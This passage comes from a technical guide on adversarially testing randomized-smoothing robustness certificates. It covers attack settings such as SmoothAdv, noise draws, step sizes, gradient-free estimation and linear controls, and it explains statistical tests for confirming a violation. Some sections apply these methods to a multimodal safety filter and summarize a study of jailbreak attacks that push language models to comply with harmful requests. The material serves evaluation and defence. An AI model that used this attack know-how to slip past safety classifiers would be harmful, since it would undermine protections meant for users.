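Salman and colleagues note that the gradient in step 4 is biased when m is finite, although it converges to the true gradient as m grows. The bias comes from dividing by an estimated average, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Step 5 discards the length, so with fixed-length steps, an attack that minimised the average probability without taking the log would follow the same path.

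Attacks on images often keep every pixel between 0 and 1, as the attack of Cullen and colleagues does. The Gaussian certificate covers all perturbations shorter than R, including those that push a pixel outside this range. To test the whole claim, a tester can leave out the restriction.

### How many draws per step

In 2019 Salman and colleagues measured how the strength of SmoothAdv depends on m, the number of noise draws. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers that Cohen and colleagues had trained with noise levels from 0.12 to 1.0, using 20 steps and between 1 and 128 draws. With m = 1, SmoothAdv was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. More draws made it stronger and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy, but Salman and colleagues saw no noticeable improvement beyond 128 draws.

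The weak result at m = 1 is expected. With a single draw, the log of the average and the average of the logs are equal, so the attack is optimized against only one noisy copy. The flattening at 128 also fits the statistics of averages, since the random error in the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Increasing m from 1 to 128 divides the error by about 11, and increasing it from 128 to 1,000 divides the remaining error by less than 3.

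Using more noise draws does not make up for a poor objective. Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 draws in each of 20 steps, eight times as many as Salman and colleagues needed, but their objective averaged the log probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves.

The figure of 128 comes from work on small images with 2019 networks, so a tester with a different model should increase m until the attack stops improving. Delattre and colleagues used 1,000 draws for their text-and-image filter in 2026.

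The success rates in the 2019 experiment also depend on how many noisy copies the defended system uses to classify each attacked image. Salman and colleagues count an abstention as an error, and when they gave PREDICT more copies, it abstained less and accuracy under attack rose. Some of the attack's successes were therefore abstentions, which do not violate a certificate.

### Fixed or fresh noise

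Salman and colleagues draw the noise vectors once and reuse them at every step, which they say helps to stabilise the attack. The search then minimises a fixed function, so a step that raises the average probability is a bad step. With fresh noise at each step, the average could also change by chance.

Fixed noise can lead to overfitting. After 20 steps, δ may work better with those m vectors than with noise in general, which would make the attack's estimated average too low. This is more likely when m is small. Cohen and colleagues drew new noise at each step, so their attack used 20,000 different noise vectors in 20 steps, whereas SmoothAdv with m = 128 uses only 128. A tester can combine the two methods by keeping the noise for several steps and then replacing it. The final count in step 8 needs fresh noise in either case.

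*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a related attack that used eight noise draws, held fixed for 20 steps, and became much less effective at large noise levels. That attack perturbs training data and averages losses instead of probabilities, so it is only loosely comparable. Still, more noise makes the noisy copies differ more from each other, so eight of them give a less accurate estimate of the average.

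### Step size and restarts

Salman and colleagues set the step size to 2r/T. For r = 0.64 and T = 20 steps, each step has length 0.064, so the steps together could cover 1.28, twice the allowed distance. The attack can therefore reach the edge of the allowed region in about half its steps and use the rest to search along the edge for a better direction.

If the step size does not depend on r, the attack can be unable to reach radius r. Cohen and colleagues used steps of 0.1, so 20 steps could cover at most 2.0. That was enough at σ = 0.25, where they ran the attack, because the largest radius CERTIFY can return there is about 0.95. At σ = 1.0 the maximum is about 3.8, and the same settings could cover at most about half that distance.

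The average probability can have many local minima, and a search from δ = 0 with one set of noise vectors finds at most one of them. The tester can restart from random perturbations, with new noise each time, and keep the best result. Each restart takes little compute compared with certification. A run with 20 steps and 128 draws needs 2,560 forward passes through the network and the same number of backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this equals about 7,700 forward passes, or 8% of the 100,000 that CERTIFY makes for one image.

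### Soft probabilities as a stand-in for votes

The certificate is based on votes, but SmoothAdv minimises an average of probabilities, so it can favour a perturbation that flips fewer votes. Suppose one perturbation gives A a probability of 0.55 on each of two noisy copies, and another gives it 0.90 and 0.30. The averages are 0.55 and 0.60, so SmoothAdv favours the first perturbation, which leaves both votes with A, even though the second flips one of them.

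SmoothAdv attacks averaged probabilities instead of vote counts because averaged probabilities are differentiable, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also explains. Salman and colleagues found that the attack still produces good adversarial examples for the classifier that counts votes.

Sharpening the softmax brings the probabilities closer to votes. The softmax, the network's last layer, turns each label's raw score L into a probability proportional to exp(βL), where β is normally 1. As β grows, the leading label's probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0. With β = 5, the copies at 0.55 move to 0.73, while those at 0.90 and 0.30 move to nearly 1 and about 0.01. The averages are now 0.73 and 0.51, so the attack selects the perturbation that flips a vote.

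But a large β shrinks the gradient on most copies towards zero, as happens with real votes. Salman and colleagues suggest varying β but caution that this may not help, because a better objective may be harder to optimise. A tester could start with β = 1 and raise it during the attack, so that the early steps have useful gradients and the late ones optimise a close approximation of the vote.

Cullen and colleagues use another substitute, the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random numbers to the log-probabilities and then applies a softmax with adjustable sharpness. When the sharpness is high, the output is close to a single random choice of label but still has a gradient.

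### Differentiating through a denoiser

Some smoothed classifiers remove the added noise before classifying. Delattre and colleagues, for example, place a denoiser before the image input of an existing safety classifier, so that the classifier receives images like those it was trained on. The certificate's base classifier is then the denoiser and the safety classifier together, so the attack has to compute its gradient through both.

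Treating the denoiser as if it returned its input unchanged during the backward pass saves memory. But a denoiser can remove part of the perturbation along with the noise, so an attack that uses this shortcut may make changes that never reach the classifier. If the attack fails, the shortcut may be the reason.

The difficulty grows with the number of denoising steps. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) proposes a certified design that uses many steps of a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns noise into an image. Backpropagation through these steps has to store or recompute the result of each one for every noise draw. If the steps add more randomness, the attack must average over that too. When the full gradient takes too much computation, a tester can use a shortcut and compare its gradient with the full one on a few images, or use one of the methods for models without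 gradients.

### Matching the certificate's noise

The attack has to draw its noise from the distribution the certificate uses. With a smaller σ, it would minimise the smoothed probability of a different classifier. Delattre and colleagues match both the text and image noise of their filter and optimise the probability that the certificate bounds.

The attack must also add its noise before the image is standardised, as Cohen and colleagues do, so that σ and the radius refer to ordinary pixel values. Networks usually standardise an image by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviations are about 0.2. Noise added with σ = 0.5 after standardisation would therefore be only a fifth as large as intended, and a perturbation with a length of 0.64 after standardisation would have a length of about 0.13 in pixel values.

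The tester may also add noise to an image before sending it to a system that adds its own. The variances then add up, so adding noise with σ = 0.5 twice has the same effect as adding noise with σ of about 0.71 once.

### When gradients are unavailable

Without access to the network's internals, a tester can estimate the gradient from outputs alone. Salman and colleagues use Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian noise, according to which the gradient of the average probability equals

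E[η F_A(x + δ + η)]/σ².

Each noise vector contributes its direction to the estimate, weighted by the probability of A on that noisy copy. If noise in some direction tends to preserve label A, the estimate points in that direction, and the attack moves the opposite way. The estimate is unbiased and needs no backward pass. It also works if F_A is replaced by a vote that is 1 for A and 0 for any other label, so the attack can minimise the smoothed probability directly instead of a soft approximation.

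Salman and colleagues found this attack quite weak and suspected that its gradient estimate varies too much. A calculation for the running example supports this suspicion. When the smoothed probability is 0.90 and σ = 0.5, their inequality limits the length of the true gradient to 0.35. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and with 128 draws the random error in the estimate has a length of about 9, roughly 26 times the longest possible gradient. Reducing the error to 0.35 would take about 90,000 draws per step.

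Subtracting 0.90 from every vote before averaging reduces the number of draws needed to about 9,000. It doesn't change the expected value, because the noise has mean zero. With backpropagation, 128 draws are enough. Without it, the number of draws needed also grows in proportion to image size.

These estimates require the label of each noisy copy. A tester who sees only the finite-sample classifier's final decision could lower the smoothed probability from 0.90 to 0.70 and see no progress, because a majority vote over 101 copies returns A almost every time at either value. For a test of the certificate, the operator should provide the individual votes or let the tester query the base classifier directly.

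Labels are also enough to measure how well a candidate perturbation works. In *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) send many noisy copies of an input to the target model in parallel, count the wrong labels, and compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of an error. The same procedure gives an upper confidence bound on the smoothed probability of A if it is run on the base classifier with the certificate's noise and counts every label other than A as an error.

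A transfer attack avoids the estimation problem by using another model's gradients, but it may optimise the wrong objective. In Li's transfer attacks, smoothing the language model reduced the success rate by an average of 7.5 percentage points on one dataset and 3.6 on the other. The smoothed model may have been more robust, or the perturbations may have failed only because they were designed without accounting for the noise.

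Attacks on discrete inputs such as text search over candidates instead of taking gradient steps, because a token cannot change by a small amount. The attack proposes changes within the certified budget, estimates the smoothed probability for each one and keeps the best. The objective and the final count stay the same.

### Using the certificate to choose the step

SmoothAdv looks for the lowest probability it can reach with a perturbation up to an allowed length. Cullen and colleagues instead look for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer, and they use certificates to speed up the search. If an image has a certified radius of 0.64, no shorter perturbation can change the label, so their attack doesn't search within that radius.

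At each point, the attack estimates the smoothed probabilities from noisy copies and computes a certified radius. It then moves in the direction that narrows the gap between the two most likely labels. Each step is slightly longer than the radius, by a margin of 1% to 10% in the experiments. With a 5% margin, the first step in the running example has length 0.67, while PGD with steps of 0.1 would need seven steps to leave the certified region.

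If the smoothed classifier still returns A at the new point, the certificate there rules out a second region, which may overlap the first. The attack records all such regions and uses a binary search to find the shortest step in the current direction that ends outside all of them. It also limits the length of each step to a set range. If the upper limit is smaller than the certified radius, the step still ends inside the current point's certified region.

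Once the attack has changed the label, it can use certificates to shrink the perturbation. Suppose it reaches label B at distance 1.1 from the original image, where the certified radius is 0.2. Every point within that radius also has label B, so the attack can move 0.19 back towards the original image and still succeed. It then computes a new certificate at distance 0.91 and repeats the step. Near the boundary between the labels, the radii and the steps shrink towards zero. Because every later point keeps label B, the attack can miss a closer perturbation that leads to a third label.

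The attack does not need a published radius, because anyone who knows σ and the smoothed probabilities can compute one. A rough estimate of σ can also be enough. In some experiments, an estimate 50% too high still led to shorter perturbations.

The long steps save time. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the median attack took 4.5 seconds, compared with 51 seconds for PGD aimed at the same smoothed classifier. The method changed the label of fewer images than PGD did (63% versus 82%), but its perturbations were shorter.

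This method is poorly suited to testing whether a certificate is correct, because it assumes the radius is valid and skips the region where any violation would lie. SmoothAdv with r just below R is better for that purpose. But the method can still expose a contradiction on the way back, if a region certified for B overlaps the region where the first certificate guarantees A.

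## Choosing perturbation sizes and recognising a weak attack

The length limit r determines what an attack can test. In the running example, where the certified radius R is 0.64, a tester might run the same attack with limits of 0.63, 0.70 and 5.

| Limit | What it tests | If the smoothed label changes | If it does not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63, inside the certified radius | Soundness | The certificate is false | A violation may still exist |
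| 0.70, just beyond the radius | Tightness | The true distance lies between 0.64 and 0.70 | Either the certificate is loose or the attack is weak |
| 5, far beyond the radius | The attack itself | The attack can work | The attack is probably faulty |

A changed label outside the radius refutes nothing, however often it happens, because the certificate makes no claim about the label there.

The perturbation limits should be multiples of each image's own radius. With a fixed limit of 0.5, an attack measures tightness on an image with a radius of 0.2 but tests soundness on one with a radius of 0.9, so a success rate that combines the two has no clear meaning.

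A tester also needs to try several perturbation limits inside the radius. With a limit of 0.63, an attack that minimises the smoothed probability will usually move to the edge, where the floor is only 0.51. It could miss a perturbation of length 0.25 that lowers the probability to 0.75, below the floor of 0.78 at that distance.

### How far outside the radius attacks succeed

Cohen and colleagues tested how tight their certificates were on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They certified each image at α = 0.01 and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. They then ran a 20-step attack, limiting the perturbation to multiples of each image's certified radius. At 1.5 times the radius, the attack changed the label of some images, so the certified radius for those images is at least two thirds of the distance to the nearest label change. Results for the images that withstood the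 attack are harder to interpret, because the attack maximised the average log loss instead of minimising the smoothed probability of the correct label.

Cullen and colleagues measured how much longer each successful attack's perturbation was than the certified radius, as a percentage of the radius, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An excess of 56% means that the perturbation was 1.56 times as long as the radius. The table compares their attack, which uses certificates to choose its steps, with PGD aimed at the same smoothed classifier.

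| Dataset and σ | Own attack: labels changed | Own attack: median excess | PGD: labels changed | PGD: median excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 90% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 97% | 90% | 99% | 123% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 91% | 56% | 92% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 96% | 56% | 99% | 77% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 63% | 127% | 82% | 211% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52% | 157% | 91% | 188% |

None of these results contradicts a certificate, and Cullen and colleagues say explicitly that their attack does not compromise the certificates of individual images.

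The medians cover only successful attacks. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, Cullen and colleagues' attack changed 63% of labels, so a median of 127% of the certified radius means it found a perturbation that small for fewer than a third of the images. They also counted an attack as successful only if the new label could itself be certified, which requires a perturbation some way past the decision boundary.

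Dividing by the radius makes the gap look large for images with small radii. With σ = 0.5, a clean lower bound of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, and a bound of 0.55 gives a radius of 0.06. If an attack succeeds 0.15 beyond the radius in both cases, the excess is 13% for the first image and about 240% for the second. This probably explains part of why the paper also found that the excess grew as the probability of the leading label fell. Reporting the absolute gap next to the percentage avoids the problem.

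The excess was even larger for classifiers that Cullen and colleagues trained with MACER, a method intended to enlarge certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the median excess of their attack was between 2,308% and 12,654%. The perturbations were about as long as before, with median lengths from 0.83 to 1.38, but the certified radii were only about a tenth as large. Cullen and colleagues suggest that a wider range of attack settings would narrow the gap. But they also note that MACER should increase the average radius by 10% to 20%, so radii this small are a reason to check the training and certification too.

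Maho and colleagues attacked 200 ImageNet images with three black-box attacks, which use only the label that the finite-sample classifier returns. Each attack was limited to 2,000 queries per image. They smoothed an ordinary network with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.15, and a network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25. The perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii.

A gap like this can have three causes. The real classifier may be more robust than the worst-case classifier in the proof, the statistical lower bound may have reduced the certified radius, or the attack may have missed smaller perturbations.

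### Information that the certificate discards

The certificate has to allow for every base classifier with the same smoothed probability at x. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that this constraint also applies to other kinds of noise, including noise on text.

The formula for masked text shows how pessimistic the worst case can be. If the noise hides each token with probability β and an attacker replaces d tokens, the floor on the smoothed probability after the attack is p_A − (1 − β^d), where p_A is the lower bound for the clean text. The bracketed term is the share of noisy copies in which at least one replaced token is visible. With β = 0.9 and two replaced tokens, this share is 19%, so a clean lower bound of 0.99 gives a floor of 0.80. The proof therefore allows for a classifier that mislabels every copy showing at least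 one replaced token. A real classifier would probably label many of these copies correctly, keeping its smoothed probability well above the floor.

For images, Ettedgui and colleagues calculated the loss exactly for simple decision boundaries. They used noise spread evenly over a ball around the input, so an attack moves the ball. The certificate is calculated without any information about the region that only the moved ball covers, so it must assume that every point there has the wrong label.

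In two dimensions, moving the ball by a tenth of its radius leaves 94% of the new ball inside the old one. In 3,072 dimensions, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, the same move leaves only about 0.6%, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. If the base classifier returned A everywhere, the true smoothed probability of A after this attack would be 100%, but the certificate could guarantee only about 0.6%. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that, for the sharpest boundaries they study, the loss approaches this extreme as the dimension grows.

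Gaussian noise does not have this problem, because it has no edge. A base classifier that always returned A would have a smoothed probability of 1 and, without sampling error, an infinite certified radius. But the Gaussian certificate also ignores the shape of the boundary, as the one-dimensional example in the first section showed.

More measurements can recover some of the lost radius without changing the smoothed classifier. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also measures how often the base classifier returns the label under a second noise distribution, for example one that contains only short noise vectors. Only classifiers that match both measurements then count as possible worst cases, which rules out many of the most harmful ones.

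With two labels, one extra measurement can in principle recover the exact distance to the boundary. This requires a second distribution that covers exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of the labels, and nobody knows how to find that region for a large network. Li and colleagues also prove a result under the weaker condition that the base classifier makes no errors on the shorter noise vectors. With a suitable variant of Gaussian noise, their certified radius then grows at least as fast as 0.02σ√d for large d, where d is now the number of pixel values. The standard certificate does not grow with image size under this condition. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the extra measurement gave consistently larger radii with the usual 100,000 draws.

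A tester can use such a method to explain part of a gap without improving the attack. Suppose the standard radius is 0.64, the extra measurement raises it to 0.80, and the best attack succeeds at 1.10. At least 0.16 of the original 0.46 gap comes from information that the standard certificate does not use. The remaining 0.30 could still have any of the three causes.

### Radius lost to sampling

The statistical loss is easier to measure. In the running example, 90,300 of 100,000 noisy copies received label A. If the true smoothed probability were exactly 0.903, the radius would be 0.649. The clean lower bound of 0.90 gives 0.641, so the loss is less than 0.01, which is far too small to explain why the attack succeeds only at 1.10. With 903 votes out of 1,000, the bound would fall to about 0.87 and the radius to about 0.57, making the loss ten times as large.

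The loss is greatest for images on which the base classifier almost never makes a mistake. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius reaches its maximum of about 1.9 for σ = 0.5, whether the true distance is 2 or 20. An attack at 1.1 times this radius may then fail because no adversarial perturbation of that size exists. A tester who wants to measure tightness should report these images separately or certify them again with more draws.

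Certifying again with ten times as many draws also shows how much of a gap is statistical. If the radius barely changes, the gap must come from the worst-case argument or from the attack. Changing α has less effect. When Cohen and colleagues varied it on ImageNet, certified accuracy changed little.

### When randomness hides the weakness

Cullen and colleagues also tried the Carlini–Wagner attack, an older method that minimises the length of the perturbation plus a penalty for keeping the original label. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, its median excess was 4,747%, compared with 127% for their own attack on the same classifier. A tester who had run only Carlini–Wagner might have concluded that the classifier was nearly 50 times as robust as certified.

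Results from Maho and colleagues give stronger evidence that noise can make a search fail. They used 10, 50 or 100 noisy copies per vote, and all three black-box attacks needed larger perturbations with fewer copies. The boundary of the smoothed classifier g does not depend on the number of copies, so the increase must come from the randomness of the vote.

Maho and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' use of binary search, which finds a point on the boundary between two labels by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half in which the label changes. Near the boundary, a vote over 10 copies often returns the wrong label, which sends the search into the wrong half. HopSkipJump, one of the three attacks, then estimates the direction of the boundary from a point that is not on it. RayS, which depends less on binary search, was affected less.

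A random vote also makes it harder for an attack to succeed, but this effect is too small to explain the results. To win a vote over 10 copies 80% of the time at σ = 0.15, an attacker must move the input at least about 0.05 further, while the perturbations in these experiments had average lengths above 10.

Maho and colleagues conclude that a few copies are enough for a practical defence. This may be true against the attacks they ran, but an attacker can send the same image ten times and combine the answers. Their comparison also fixed the number of queries, so the attacks on the 100-copy classifier used ten times as many noisy copies in total as those on the 10-copy classifier. When testing a certificate, the tester should instead use as many copies as possible, because any difficulty the vote adds to the search makes a violation harder to find.

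The black-box distances also rank classifiers poorly. Against RayS, the network trained on noise and smoothed with σ = 0.25 appeared less robust than an ordinary unsmoothed network. But when Cohen and colleagues attacked an undefended network using its gradients, its accuracy fell well below the accuracy they could certify for smoothed classifiers. RayS probably missed much shorter perturbations on the ordinary network.

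Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They tested seven defences against attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, using 50 requests and three models. The attacker had full knowledge of each defence and could add 20 tokens to a request. They measured robustness as the share of responses that a word-matching test classified as refusals.

| Type of defence | Robustness under attack |
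|---|---|
| Deterministic (four defences) | 0% to 2% |
| Randomized (three defences) | 62% to 88% |

Each figure comes from only 50 requests, but sampling error cannot explain a difference this large. Chen and colleagues attribute it to randomness obstructing the search, not to real robustness. They argue that 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean, so they would expect a safety detector to fail in the worst case.

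That argument is plausible, but they did not find the missing attacks, and their certificates do not settle the matter either. For a Llama-3-8B safety detector with random token replacement, the average certified budget was 6.41 replaced tokens in the part of the input that the attacker controls. Between about 6 and 20 tokens, neither the certificate nor the attack shows whether the detector is robust. One could test the explanation with more computation, by averaging over more noisy copies at each attack step. If randomness is the main obstacle, the attack should then succeed more often.

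### Checking that the attack works

A tester should first run the whole evaluation without an attack. The finite-sample classifier abstains or returns a different label on some unattacked images, and a report that omits this rate may count those failures as attack successes. Random perturbations of the same length as the attack's are a useful second baseline. A random perturbation of length 0.5 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.01 in any given direction, so it should hardly change the smoothed probability. If the attack does no better than random perturbations, its gradient is probably wrong.

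The success rate should rise with the length limit. A fall, such as the one in Li's intrusion-detection experiment, is a sign of a weak search. The rate should also approach 100% when the limit is large enough to erase the image's content. Cullen and colleagues included attacks this large in their parameter search and describe them as almost guaranteed to succeed.

If the curve levels off early, running another attack may help explain why. On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, PGD changed 91% of labels and the attack of Cullen and colleagues changed 52%, so PGD fooled many of the images on which their attack failed. Cullen and colleagues found that the largest permitted step had the most influence on success, and they suggest extending its range. At σ = 0.5, their attack found the shortest perturbation for 84% of the ImageNet images, PGD for 13% and DeepFool, another older attack, for 3%. A tester should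 therefore run several attacks and keep the shortest perturbation for each image.

More noise draws, steps and restarts should make the attack stronger until the results level off. When Chen and colleagues raised the number of steps from 100 to 500 against one deterministic defence, the success rate rose from 88.0% to 99.3%. When they optimised against the model without its filter and then tested on the complete system, the 100-step success rate fell to 8.0%. Another variant succeeded on 42%, 82% and 4% of requests in three runs that differed only in their random seed, so a single run could have made the defence look either strong or weak.

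The results of a search with useless gradients also level off, so levelling off does not prove that an attack is strong. The tester therefore needs a control with a known answer.

A linear classifier with two labels provides a test case in which the size of the smallest successful perturbation is known. It returns A on one side of a flat boundary and B on the other, depending only on wᵀx + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged and that the certified radius, computed from the exact smoothed probability, equals the true distance to the boundary, |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖. The best perturbation points straight at the boundary, and an attack in that direction must succeed just beyond the radius.

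The control should use the same attack code, noise and length limits as the real test. Because of sampling, the radius CERTIFY prints will be slightly smaller than the true distance to the boundary, so the limit should be slightly larger than the printed radius. In the running example, a linear classifier with a smoothed probability of 0.903 has its boundary at a distance of 0.649, and the printed radius is about 0.641. With a limit of 1.05 times the printed radius, or 0.673, the best perturbation lowers the smoothed probability to 0.48. A count over 10,000 fresh noisy copies is enough to distinguish this from 1/2, but a vote over 100 is not.

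The linear control also measures how efficient the attack is. Suppose an attack with a limit of 0.70 lowers the smoothed probability from 0.903 to 0.60. This is a drop of 1.05 on the Φ⁻¹ scale, and multiplying by σ = 0.5 gives a movement of 0.52 towards the boundary. That is only 75% of the permitted length, so the attack's direction is wrong or it has not taken enough steps. The tester can make this comparison at any distance, including inside the radius, because a linear classifier's smoothed probability in the worst direction always equals the probability floor.

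A linear classifier is easy to attack, so this control detects gross errors, such as a reversed gradient, a length limit in the wrong units or noise of the wrong size. It does not show that the attack can find the best direction on a deep network, where the gradient changes from point to point.

The tester can check the gradient on the real network by taking a short step against it and comparing the measured drop in average probability with the predicted drop. If the gradient of the average probability has length 0.2 at the original image, a step of length 0.05 should lower the average by about 0.01. Using the same noise vectors before and after the step makes such a small change visible. If the average falls by much less, the gradient may be wrong or too noisy, perhaps because of a shortcut through a denoiser, and the tester should fix it before interpreting any failed attack as robustness.

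## Deciding whether the threshold was crossed

An attack ends with a perturbed image and an estimate of that image's smoothed probability. The estimate comes from a limited number of noisy copies, and the attack kept this image because its estimate was low. A harmless image can therefore look like a violation. To rule this out, the tester needs a second measurement, set up as a hypothesis test on one fixed image:

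1. Save the perturbed image, leave it unchanged from then on, and measure its distance from the original again using the saved copy.
2. Choose the limit to test, the number of noisy copies n, and the acceptable chance of a false alarm.
3. Draw n new noise vectors, run the base classifier on the n noisy copies, and count the votes for the certified label A.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the smoothed probability of A, and report a violation only if the whole range up to this bound lies below the limit.

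The limit is either the decision threshold or the probability floor at that distance. Step 4 uses the upper Clopper–Pearson bound, whereas CERTIFY uses the lower one.

For a majority vote, the limit is 1/2. Suppose 520 of 1,000 noisy copies receive a label other than A. This does not establish a violation, because the 99% lower bound on the probability of a wrong vote is only 0.48. If that probability were exactly 1/2, 520 or more wrong votes would occur about 11% of the time. With 5,200 wrong votes out of 10,000, the lower bound rises to 0.508, which establishes a violation. A count that high would occur about once in 30,000 tests if the probability were 1/2.

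With 1,000 copies, the tester would need at least 538 wrong votes to conclude that the threshold was crossed. A count of 520 is too low for that conclusion, but it does not rule out a crossing either, because it is also compatible with a wrong-vote probability of 0.55. The tester should report the test as inconclusive.

The same rule applies to the floor. In the running example, the floor at distance 0.5 is 0.61. If A receives 580 of 1,000 votes, the upper bound on its probability is about 0.62, which is just above the floor, so the test is undecided. If A receives 5,800 of 10,000, the upper bound is 0.59, which is below the floor and contradicts the theorem, although A still wins the vote.

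### Why the attack's own draws do not count

Step 3 is needed even though the attack has already classified thousands of noisy copies. The attack used those copies to choose the perturbation, so reusing them makes the result look worse for the certificate than it is.

Suppose an attack produces 100 candidate perturbations and scores each one on a separate set of 1,000 noise vectors, and the true probability of a wrong vote is exactly 0.50 for every candidate. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the highest of 100 such scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring candidate will therefore appear to have a wrong-vote probability of about 0.54.

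A tester applying the 538-vote rule to these scores would find at least one apparent violation in 59% of such searches. If the tester instead keeps the best candidate fixed and draws new noise, that candidate reaches 538 votes less than 1% of the time.

Larger samples don't solve the problem. With 10,000 noise vectors per candidate, the best candidate's estimate is 0.51 instead of 0.54, but the test also requires a smaller margin to declare a crossing, so false alarms remain about as common. CERTIFY uses two separate sets of draws to avoid the same problem.

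A gradient attack adjusts the perturbation step by step to fit its noise vectors instead of picking from a list of candidates, so the calculation for 100 candidates does not give the size of its bias. Fresh noise removes the bias in either case, because it is independent of everything the attack did.

The confirmation has to use newly drawn noise. Many evaluation scripts fix the random seed so that others can reproduce the results. If the attack and the confirmation both start from that seed, they may use the same noise vectors. Choosing a new seed after step 1 is enough to avoid this, and Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the seed need not stay secret forever.

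The votes must also be independent of each other, as Voráček and Hein require for certification. Reloading the model before the confirmation prevents anything it stored during the attack from affecting the count.

### How many copies to draw

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes a trade-off between the number of noisy copies, the chance of wrongly claiming robustness and the chance of wrongly denying it. Certification usually uses 100,000 copies and sets the chance of wrongly claiming robustness at 0.001, without setting the chance of wrongly denying it. This can waste a lot of computation when the true probability is far from the threshold. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 copies are enough to tell a true probability of 0.5 from 0.4 with an error rate of about 2 in a billion.

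The first priority in an attack test is to avoid wrongly reporting a violation. The test can also miss a real violation, and its chance of detecting one is called its power. Power depends on how far the true probability lies beyond the limit. For a limit of 1/2 and 99% confidence, a power of 95% requires roughly the following numbers of copies.

| True probability of a wrong vote | Noisy copies needed |
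|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1,600 |
| 0.52 | 10,000 |
| 0.51 | 40,000 |
| 0.501 | 4 million |

With only 1,000 copies, the test would detect a true value of 0.52 about 13% of the time. Halving the distance to the limit quadruples the number of copies needed, so no practical test can detect a probability only slightly beyond the limit.

A tester who responds to an undecided result by repeatedly adding copies and rerunning an ordinary 99% test has more than a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the true probability is exactly 1/2 and the tester never stops, a false alarm is eventually certain. Voráček notes that an ordinary confidence interval uses the entire allowed failure probability on the first test, leaving none for a second.

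One remedy is to plan the rounds in advance and divide the budget between them. A tester could give 0.5% each to a first round of 1,000 copies and a second round of 10,000 new ones. If the first round produced 520 wrong votes, 5,200 in the second would still establish a violation.

Voráček recommends confidence sequences, which give a new interval after every vote and limit the chance that any of these intervals is wrong. In one version, the tester starts with one unit of play money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the wrong-vote probability were 1/2. The tester bases each bet on the share of wrong votes so far. If the odds are fair, the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. The tester can therefore check after every vote and report a violation as soon as the money has grown a hundredfold and most of the votes were wrong.

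Such a test can stop early in clear cases. On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed 531 copies on average to decide whether it could certify an image at radius 0.5. An earlier method, which split the failure budget equally among four planned sample sizes, needed 1,976.

### More than two labels

With more than two labels, A can lose its majority and still be the most common label. Suppose 10,000 noisy copies of an attacked image give 4,500 votes to A, 3,000 to B and 2,500 to C. The 99% lower bound on the combined probability of the wrong labels is 0.54. This contradicts a radius from CERTIFY, but it would be false to report that the attack changed the label.

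To show that the label changed, the tester has to show that a particular rival is more probable than A. The usual method is to ignore the votes for all other labels and test whether the rival's share of the remaining votes is significantly above 1/2. Suppose that out of 10,000 copies, 4,000 are labeled A, 4,200 are labeled B and 1,800 get other labels. B has 4,200 of the 8,200 votes that went to A or B, and a lead that large would occur 1.4% of the time if the two were equally probable. At 99% confidence, the tester can therefore conclude that A's probability is below 1/2, but not that B is more probable than A.

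The tester should choose the rival label B from the attack's draws, before the confirmation begins. Picking the rival with the most votes in the confirmation would bring back the selection bias. PREDICT has to pick its two leading labels from the same votes it tests, so Cohen and colleagues use a two-sided test, for which an earlier theorem guarantees the error rate. At 99% confidence, that test requires a larger lead than a one-sided test with a fixed rival.

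### Thresholds near zero

If a safety filter's decision threshold τ is 1%, the tester can confirm a violation only if an upper bound on the smoothed probability of "Unsafe" is at most 1%.

The best possible result for the attacker is that none of the n noisy copies gets the label "Unsafe". If the true probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals α, which gives

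p = 1 − α^(1/n).

This is the counterpart of CERTIFY's highest possible lower bound, α^(1/n). Setting the upper bound equal to τ and solving for n gives

n = ln(α)/ln(1 − τ), or about ln(1/α)/τ when τ is small.

For τ = 1% and α = 1%, the exact formula gives a minimum of 459 copies. With fewer, the test cannot confirm a violation even if every copy comes back "Safe". The minimums for other thresholds are as follows.

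| Threshold τ | Copies at α = 1% | Copies at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 69,075 |

At the threshold of 0.0046% that Delattre and colleagues use for their safety filter, the minimum at α = 1% is about 100,000.

Dividing the threshold by ten multiplies the number of copies needed by ten, while making α ten times stricter increases it by only half. When the threshold is 0.1%, a score of 99% "Safe" is no evidence of a violation, even though it would be overwhelming in a majority vote.

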